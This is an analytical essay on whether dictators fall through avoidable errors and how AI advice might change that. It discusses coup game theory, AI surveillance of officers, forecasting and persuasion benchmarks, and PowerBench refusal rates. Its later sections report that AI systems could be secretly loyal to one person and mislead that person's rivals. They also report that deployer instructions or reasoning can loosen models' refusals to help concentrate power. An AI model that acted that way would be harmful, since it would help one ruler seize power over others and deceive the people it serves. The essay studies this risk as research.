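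Ioannidis, a new ruler, made errors that are hard to dispute. He backed a coup in Cyprus that provoked a Turkish invasion, and then ordered his commanders to attack Turkey on all fronts. They knew the army wasn't ready, so they refused and forced him out. Treisman rates two mistakes in this case as "very probably" contributing. But he writes that a plan agreed with the commanders would have improved the regime's chances of survival, though not Ioannidis's own position in it.

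In the Asterisk essay, Treisman adds that rulers' mistakes in poorer countries are more likely to produce another dictator, so the study misses many of the coups most relevant to this question. Many of the rulers it includes had been in office for years. Treisman suspects that new rulers make more mistakes, because they lack experience and the less competent ones soon fall. He notes that dictators' high risk of falling early fits this view, though it also fits the commitment explanation.

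The study also includes no rulers who survived. Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, warned political scientists that choosing cases by their outcome can bias the findings. If 74 percent of surviving rulers made equally serious mistakes, mistakes might be unrelated to who falls. Treisman acknowledges this and makes no general causal claims.

### Judging a decision when the ending is known

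Once people know how events turned out, the outcome looks more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. People also judge the same decision more harshly if it turned out badly, which is called outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which students rated other people's decisions about medical treatments or gambles. The students knew they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still rated the decision maker's thinking as better when the outcome was good. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, treat the two biases as independent, so correcting one may leave the other in place.

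Treisman's strongest cases use evidence from before the outcome. During the Paris riots of 1848, Adolphe Thiers, whom King Louis Philippe had just asked to form a government, begged him to accept a modest reform. It would have raised the share of the population that could vote from about 0.5 to 0.8 percent. The king refused and lost his throne. The reform might not have saved him, but he would have given up little by accepting it.

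Other cases are weaker. Treisman writes that a little more surveillance or attention to military grievances could have prevented various coups. This is easy to say about almost any successful plot, because historians know in hindsight which of the many rumours a ruler may have heard was true.

The method also gives a coder many chances to find fault. Suppose he has only a 10 percent chance of wrongly seeing each of the ten kinds of mistake. If these errors are independent, he will find at least one mistake in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, of the cases where the ruler made none. On average, only about 3 percent of episodes in Treisman's results involve a ruler who fell before any reform without having made a clear mistake. That share may be low because rulers who fall have almost always blundered, or because a careful reader can almost always find a blunder.

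Treisman rejected about 7 percent of possible mistakes because avoiding them would have required changing too much earlier history. When he excluded mistakes made more than three years before the regime began to change, the average fell only from 74 to 71 percent. Half of all episodes included at least two mistakes, so if he were wrong about one mistake in each episode, half would still include at least one. But knowing the outcome could have led him to exaggerate all the mistakes in an episode, not just one.

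A research assistant also recoded 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources. The two coders agreed 86 percent of the time on whether mistakes had contributed, but only half the time on whether a ruler had avoidably alienated civilian allies. The assistant saw more mistakes of this kind, which Treisman takes as a sign that his own coding was cautious. The disagreement also suggests that the judgment depends on who makes it. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found the same difficulty among doctors, with good agreement on whether care had harmed a patient but only fair agreement on whether the harm was preventable. Treisman and his assistant both knew that all the regimes had changed, so even perfect agreement couldn't rule out a shared bias.

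### What changes when survivors count

Suppose 100 men become dictators and 40 of them fall within three years. Suppose also that historians find that 80 percent of those who fell made serious errors, as did 60 percent of those who survived.

| | Made a serious error | Made none | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Survived | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Share that fell | 47% | 25% | 40% |

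A quarter of the rulers who made no serious error fell anyway. If the 68 who erred had chosen well and faced that same risk, 17 of them would have fallen instead of 32. Better choices would therefore have prevented 15 of the 40 falls, or 37.5 percent, although 80 percent of the fallen had erred. The same answer comes from comparing the overall risk with the risk of the rulers who didn't err:

(0.40 − 0.25) / 0.40 = 0.375.

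*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) explains how public health researchers use this formula to estimate how much disease would disappear if people avoided some risk. If better strategy could correct only half of the errors, it would prevent about 7.5 falls, or 19 percent. The other half might be impossible to correct because the rulers lacked information nobody could have given them, or because the better option required a promise their allies wouldn't have believed.

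The answer depends heavily on how many of the survivors also erred. In each row below, 40 of the 100 rulers fall and 80 percent of those 40 erred, as before.

| Share of survivors who erred | Risk of falling without an error | Preventable share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 18% | 55% |
| 20% | 14% | 64% |
| 0% | 12% | 71% |

A study that looked only at fallen rulers would find 80 percent in every row. Even if no survivor had erred, better choices would have prevented only 71 percent of falls, because some rulers who chose better would still have fallen for other reasons.

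The share also depends on what counts as an error. Levine points out that if being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, every case can be attributed to it. Similarly, if any decision a ruler later regretted counts as an error, almost every fallen ruler will have made one, and there will be hardly any rulers who made none to compare them with.

### When weakness causes the errors

The calculation assumes that rulers who err are otherwise like those who don't. A weak ruler may have to act in a hurry, hear less from allies who distrust him, or try a desperate move because he has no safer options left. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* warns that ignoring this kind of problem could lead someone to conclude that visits to the doctor cause heart disease.

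Suppose that half of the 100 rulers start out weak and half strong. Whether or not they err, 60 percent of the weak rulers and 20 percent of the strong ones fall. But 46 of the 50 weak rulers make a serious error, compared with 22 of the 50 strong ones. On average, 32 of the 68 who err will fall, and 8 of the 32 who don't, as in the first table. The formula again gives 37.5 percent, but the true preventable share is zero because errors don't change any ruler's chance of falling.

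The bias can also make the formula's figure too low. Strong rulers may be careless because they feel safe, and survive their errors because they are strong. Errors would then look less dangerous than they are for a weak ruler.

Levine argues that a figure for preventable cases means little unless someone can name an action that would prevent them and change nothing else. For instance, people can lose weight by eating less or having surgery, but the effects on their health would differ. Similarly, an ally who gets a fair hearing on the council or a new secret police force might warn a ruler against a bad appointment, but the police commander could become a threat himself.

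### When rivals choose better too

Allies and opponents also make mistakes, and these mistakes keep some rulers in power. Treisman cites the political scientist Kurt Weyland, who showed how, in both 1848 and the Arab Spring, citizens who had seen a ruler fall abroad wrongly expected the same at home, and their uprisings failed.

Suppose 50 of 100 new rulers face a coup attempt, and 40 of the attempts succeed. If the rulers made better choices, only 25 might succeed, so better strategy would have prevented 15 of the 40 failures, or 37.5 percent. But human or AI advisers could help the plotters too. If the plotters improved enough to succeed 80 percent of the time again, 40 rulers would still fall, and the preventable share would be zero.

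Rivals may also strike sooner if they know a ruler is well advised, as the commanders do in the example of the general with the perfect adviser. An estimate based only on comparing careful rulers with careless ones would leave out this effect, since the careful rulers may have been safe partly because their allies didn't expect them to be careful.

### A study that could give a real estimate

*Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* defines the preventable fraction as the share of actual cases that would disappear if everyone received a treatment. For new dictators, the treatment would be the best feasible advice. Nobody can give past rulers that advice, but a careful historical study could estimate its effect better than any existing study does.

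The study would need to include every new dictator, even those who lasted only days. Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even data on all existing countries can mislead if the factor under study affects which countries survive. A list of established dictators would have the same flaw. Researchers would have to define failure in advance, for example as removal by allies within three years. They could also use a measure of how far each ruler had consolidated power, such as the one Sumner and Gandhi (2020) developed in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*.

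They would then record how strong each ruler and his allies were on the day he took office, so they could compare rulers who started with similar strength.

For each ruler, the researchers would study decisions chosen by a fixed rule, such as his appointments in the first month and his treatment of his strongest ally after six months. Choosing the most dramatic decisions instead would tend to favor those that ended badly. The researchers would collect only documents written before each decision, such as diplomatic cables, letters and newspapers, and remove names and other clues to what happened next.

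Several coders who didn't know the outcome would estimate the ruler's chance of survival under each feasible option. They would also judge whether his allies would have noticed a different choice and found it credible, and how the allies would have responded. The ruler would count as having erred only if the coders thought another option was clearly better, given the evidence he had or could reasonably have obtained.

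Some coders would recognise a case even with the names removed, so the researchers would have to ask which cases they recognised and check whether this affected their ratings. They would also have to compare the coders' estimates with what happened. Of the rulers given a 30 percent chance of falling, about 30 percent should have fallen. If the coders couldn't predict who would fall, there would be little reason to trust their judgment about which decisions were mistakes.

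Gaps in the records would limit the study, and so would the number of dictators. With 400 rulers, and the same proportions of falls and errors as among the 100 in the first table, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 20 to 50 percent around the estimate of 37.5 percent. Sudduth's data on purges covered 438 leaders, so researchers couldn't easily find many more. That range would still rule out the idea that better choices would save nearly every new ruler who falls.

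## How much could superior AI political advice add?

Even the best study of past rulers could only estimate what good human advice would have done for them. AI may soon give rulers better advice than any human could. It could help a ruler understand his allies, avoid errors and design bargains that last. But it can't make him want to keep a promise once he would gain by breaking it, and a very good adviser would notice that opportunity sooner.

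### Better advice or fewer people to depend on

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in several fields, including strategic planning. An AI company might run millions of copies of it, each doing a month's thinking or more in a day. A leader with exclusive access to these copies could get their help forming alliances, finding legal loopholes and dismantling checks on his power.

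Separately, the authors argue that AI could replace the human labour a ruler depends on. Even dictators now rely on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them and, after a coup, even the new ruler's closest allies. The ruler would then no longer need anyone to believe his promises, though this would not make them more believable or improve his judgment.

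Superior AI political advice may arrive before loyal AI can replace soldiers and officials. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that both would require far more capable AI than existed then, but loyal AI workers would also have to be in place throughout the army and the government. Replacing soldiers is also dangerous while it is under way, because generals who expect robots to make them powerless have the same reason to strike early as generals who face a growing presidential guard. But Forethought warns that AI could make it much easier to build up a military force in secret, so the generals may not learn about the robots in time to act.

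AI could also change which people a ruler depends on. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) gives the example of China, where Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology. The state has promoted AI firms that share Xi's priorities and disciplined entrepreneurs who are more independent. If the owners of the favoured firms owe their success to Xi, they could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with the established elite. Kaire thinks nobody knows yet how far this will go.

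### When good advice causes a coup

In the earlier ten-year example, a general had a 0.5 chance of winning a coup now and a 0.45 chance from next year. He could reach a deal with the ruler because a coup was worth 400 to him and waiting was worth up to 424, including this year's income of 100. Suppose the ruler then acquires an AI adviser that will gradually help him promote loyal officers and detect conspiracies. If this cuts the general's later chance to 0.30, waiting is worth at most 100 + 0.30 × 720 = 316, which is less than 400, so he rebels even if the adviser is right about every officer.

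But if the advice also cuts the general's chance of success today to 0.3, a coup is worth only 240 to him, and he doesn't attempt one.

| Effect of AI advice | General's chance now | His chance from next year | Value of a coup now | Most he could get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.45 | 400 | 424 | A deal is possible |
| Strengthens the ruler later | 0.50 | 0.30 | 400 | 316 | Coup |
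| Strengthens the ruler at once | 0.30 | 0.30 | 240 | 316 | The general stays quiet |

With a later chance of 0.30, the general waits only if his present chance is already below about 0.4. A ruler whose advice works that fast becomes richer as well as safer, because he can keep the general loyal with 240 instead of 400. The general accepts less because he is weaker, not because the ruler's promises are more believable.

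A good adviser should see this danger and might tell the ruler to gather power more slowly. But the general would have to believe that the ruler will keep following that advice. The ruler can't easily prove that he will use only part of what his adviser can do.

AI could probably contribute more by finding deals that don't rely on the ruler's restraint. In the earlier example of the general who wanted the defence ministry, any post that gave him a lasting chance between 0.3 and 0.55 would have satisfied both men. An army has hundreds of posts, and an AI adviser could compare far more combinations of commands, budgets and deputies than a ruler. If neither side could tamper with the AI, it could also audit the government's accounts for both, as a council might. These arrangements would still fail once the allies could no longer punish the ruler for breaking them.

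### When the allies have advisers too

Forethought argues that different actors could keep one another in check if everyone had access to the same capabilities, so it recommends sharing AI's strategic abilities widely, ideally with the public. In the ten-year example, equally good advice for the general might restore his chances to 0.5 and 0.45 and make a deal possible again. The ruler would then have gained nothing, just as better-advised plotters can reduce the preventable share to zero.

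Equal advice can also start a conflict. Suppose the general thinks his chance of winning a later coup will be 0.45, when it will be 0.30. He would have waited, but his adviser corrects the estimate, and he rebels now. If he had instead overestimated the ruler's future strength, the same adviser would have prevented a needless coup.

Equal advice should help most when a ruler and a general are each sure he would win a fight. If both received the same forecast from advisers they trusted, they would have less to disagree about. But the general would be unwise to trust an adviser the ruler supplied. Forethought warns that AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person and give his opponents misleading advice.

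The general may not even know whether the ruler has a superior adviser. With s as the probability that he does, and that the general's later chance will therefore be 0.30 instead of 0.45, waiting is worth at most

424(1 − s) + 316s = 424 − 108s,

which is less than 400 whenever s is above about 0.22. A ruler who has no such adviser could therefore fall because of a rumour that he does. Officers can count the soldiers in a presidential guard, but they can't easily check what software a ruler consults, so he would find it hard to prove the rumour false.

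### Finding four plotters among 200 officers

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better technology can't free autocrats from what they call the calibration dilemma. Any system that predicts who is a threat, such as one meant to tell a ruler who is plotting, needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against the regime, while a high one misses real threats.

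The problem is severe when threats are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Investigating everyone flagged would be expensive and anger many people, while ignoring the alarms would make the system pointless.

Screening looks much more useful for a small elite, where plotters may be a larger share of the people watched. Suppose 4 of a ruler's 200 officers are plotting. A test that misses 10 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 10 percent of loyal officers will produce about 4 true alarms and 20 false ones. If both error rates fall to 1 percent, it will produce about 4 true alarms and 2 false ones, and investigators can look closely at all six.

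| Test | Plotters flagged | Loyal officers flagged | Chance that a flagged officer is plotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent error rates | About 4 | About 20 | About one in six |
| 1 percent error rates | About 4 | About 2 | About two in three |
| 1 percent error rates, but with distorted inputs | 2 | About 12 | One in seven |

Better AI could help a ruler watch his officers even if it can't reliably pick out dissidents in a whole population. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for identifying known individuals and for sorting leads that people then review. Screening officers is closer to these tasks than scanning a million strangers is, because the ruler already knows who the officers are and has files on them.

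The improvement also makes loyal officers safer. Each now has a 1 percent chance of being falsely accused, down from 10 percent, so fewer will join a coup out of fear of wrongful arrest. But this won't reassure a loyal general whose popularity makes him a potential rival, because the ruler could still dismiss him even if a perfect test showed he wasn't plotting.

The last row of the table shows how distorted inputs could erase the gain. Suppose the plotters learn what the system looks for and stop using their phones, so it finds only two of the four. Suppose also that the security chief plants evidence against ten loyal officers who are his rivals. The test now produces 2 true alarms and about 12 false ones, so a flagged officer is slightly less likely to be guilty than under the cruder test.

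Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how people distort the data by changing their behaviour once they know which signals the authorities watch, and how officials adjust it to please their superiors. In China's Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red, which kept them from travelling to a protest. A security chief who runs an AI system could similarly use it against a rival general.

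Better AI might detect some tampering, for example by comparing an accusation with travel or payment records that the security chief doesn't control. But the ruler would struggle to find out whether the error rate was 1 percent. There have been too few plots among his own officers to test the system properly, and he may never learn which of the men he dismissed were innocent. The system's examples of loyal behavior would also include officers who were only feigning loyalty.

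A ruler who can't settle on a threshold may swing between extremes. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", and their main example is China's sudden retreat from its zero-covid controls in December 2022. Qasim made a roughly similar swing within a ruling elite when he executed nationalist officers, then issued pardons two years later.

### From political forecasts to political advice

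In the 1980s the CIA began forecasting political bargaining with computer models called Policon and Factions, which drew on Bueno de Mesquita's work. Experts estimated what each participant in a dispute wanted, how much influence he had and how much he cared about the issue. The models then calculated how the participants would put pressure on one another and where they would probably settle.

According to a Hoover Institution article, Stanley Feder, who evaluated the model at the CIA, said it was accurate 90 percent of the time. He said it was also more specific than the agency's analysts, whose forecasts were vague even when they were right. A study of 21 decisions in the European Community put the probability that the predicted outcome occurred at 97 percent.

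Bueno de Mesquita later built a new model and tested it on European Union data. It beat competing models in most tests, according to the abstract reproduced in *Political Scenario Prediction Using Game theory* (2024). It did better the closer the setting was to the competitive and potentially coercive politics it assumes, which is encouraging for applying it to a junta. The introduction to a talk in Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* credits him with correctly predicting who would succeed the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, but it lists only his successes.

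This is a good record for disputes in which experts know roughly what everyone wants. Unlike officials in Brussels, who state their demands openly, a general planning a coup hides what he wants, so a model that relied on his public position would start from a false input. High accuracy can also be uninformative when events are rare. If 5 percent of dictators face a coup attempt each year, someone who always predicts no attempt is right 95 percent of the time but misses every attempt.

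AI systems can find and weigh much of the evidence themselves, and they now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now considers it close to their level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

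Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the ForecastBench comparison uses superforecasts from 2024, made by people working largely alone, and questions unlike those that decision-makers ask. The company sells human forecasts, but its objection about the questions matters here. Some of the questions came with a prediction-market price, which already combines many people's judgments, and Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested clearly beat the prices they had seen. A dictator has no market price to consult when judging whether a particular colonel will join a plot next month.

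Advice also requires conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a ruler dismisses a general and what will happen if he doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts told him that AI was improving but was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

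Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a ruler, because it may not show what his decision would cause. In the earlier example of 100 purges, 13 percent brought the ruler down, but 40 percent of those against strong allies did. A forecaster who knows only that a ruler will purge should put the risk at 13 percent. A ruler who takes this figure as permission to purge strong allies is making a serious mistake. AI could avoid this mistake by considering the allies' strength and other causes separately, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well this works. Researchers at the institute are testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game that they can replay from the same point after changing one decision, which is impossible with a real purge.

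A ruler who knows what deal he wants must still get his allies to accept it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested AI's persuasiveness on more than 19,000 people. In one experiment, conversations with AI models raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 points for a campaign video. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, and the participants had little to lose by changing their minds.

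Negotiating with a general is harder. He has a lot to lose, and he knows that the ruler benefits from being believed. If AI makes dishonest rulers sound as sincere as honest ones, a sensible general will give less weight to what any ruler says. Persuasion could help a ruler explain a deal that his allies can enforce, but it can't replace their power to enforce it.

### Whether AI models would agree to help

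A capable adviser is no use to a ruler if it refuses to help him. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese AI models on requests from people who wanted to change who held power, in settings from workplaces to governments. None of the requests mentioned illegal or harmful means.

| What the user wanted | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
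| To make someone else lose power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |

When the user wanted to take power, the 24 models refused 13.8 percent of requests aimed at an individual and 41.3 percent of those aimed at a society, and every model refused the first kind less often. This offers little protection to a ruler's allies, because he usually moves against them one at a time. A request to reassign a troublesome general can also look like ordinary management.

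The most permissive model refused about 1 percent of all power-shifting requests and the strictest about 35 percent, so a ruler could choose one that suited him. The test may understate refusals for requests that openly involve arrests or force. But it measured only each model's first answer, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Martorell and colleagues found in a preliminary test of eight models that reasoning lowered refusals.

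Some developers have rules against such help. According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. Forethought proposes further measures, such as training AI to obey the law and barring government AI from serving partisan interests. It designed its proposals for democracies, and they would be hard to apply inside a dictatorship. A dictator can usually dismiss his defence minister legally, and if he can't, he can often change the law.

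Whoever deploys a model can also change how it behaves. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) found in *AuAu* that a simple authoritarian instruction made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. They did not measure the quality of the models' political advice. A government that runs its own model could presumably also instruct it to be more willing to help.

Strict rules for AI models could make some rulers safer. If every capable model refused to help a ruler weaken his allies, and the allies knew it, the general's later chance of winning would stay at 0.45, so he could wait instead of moving against the ruler now. But one willing model would be enough to cut that chance to 0.30, and the general can't see which model the ruler uses.
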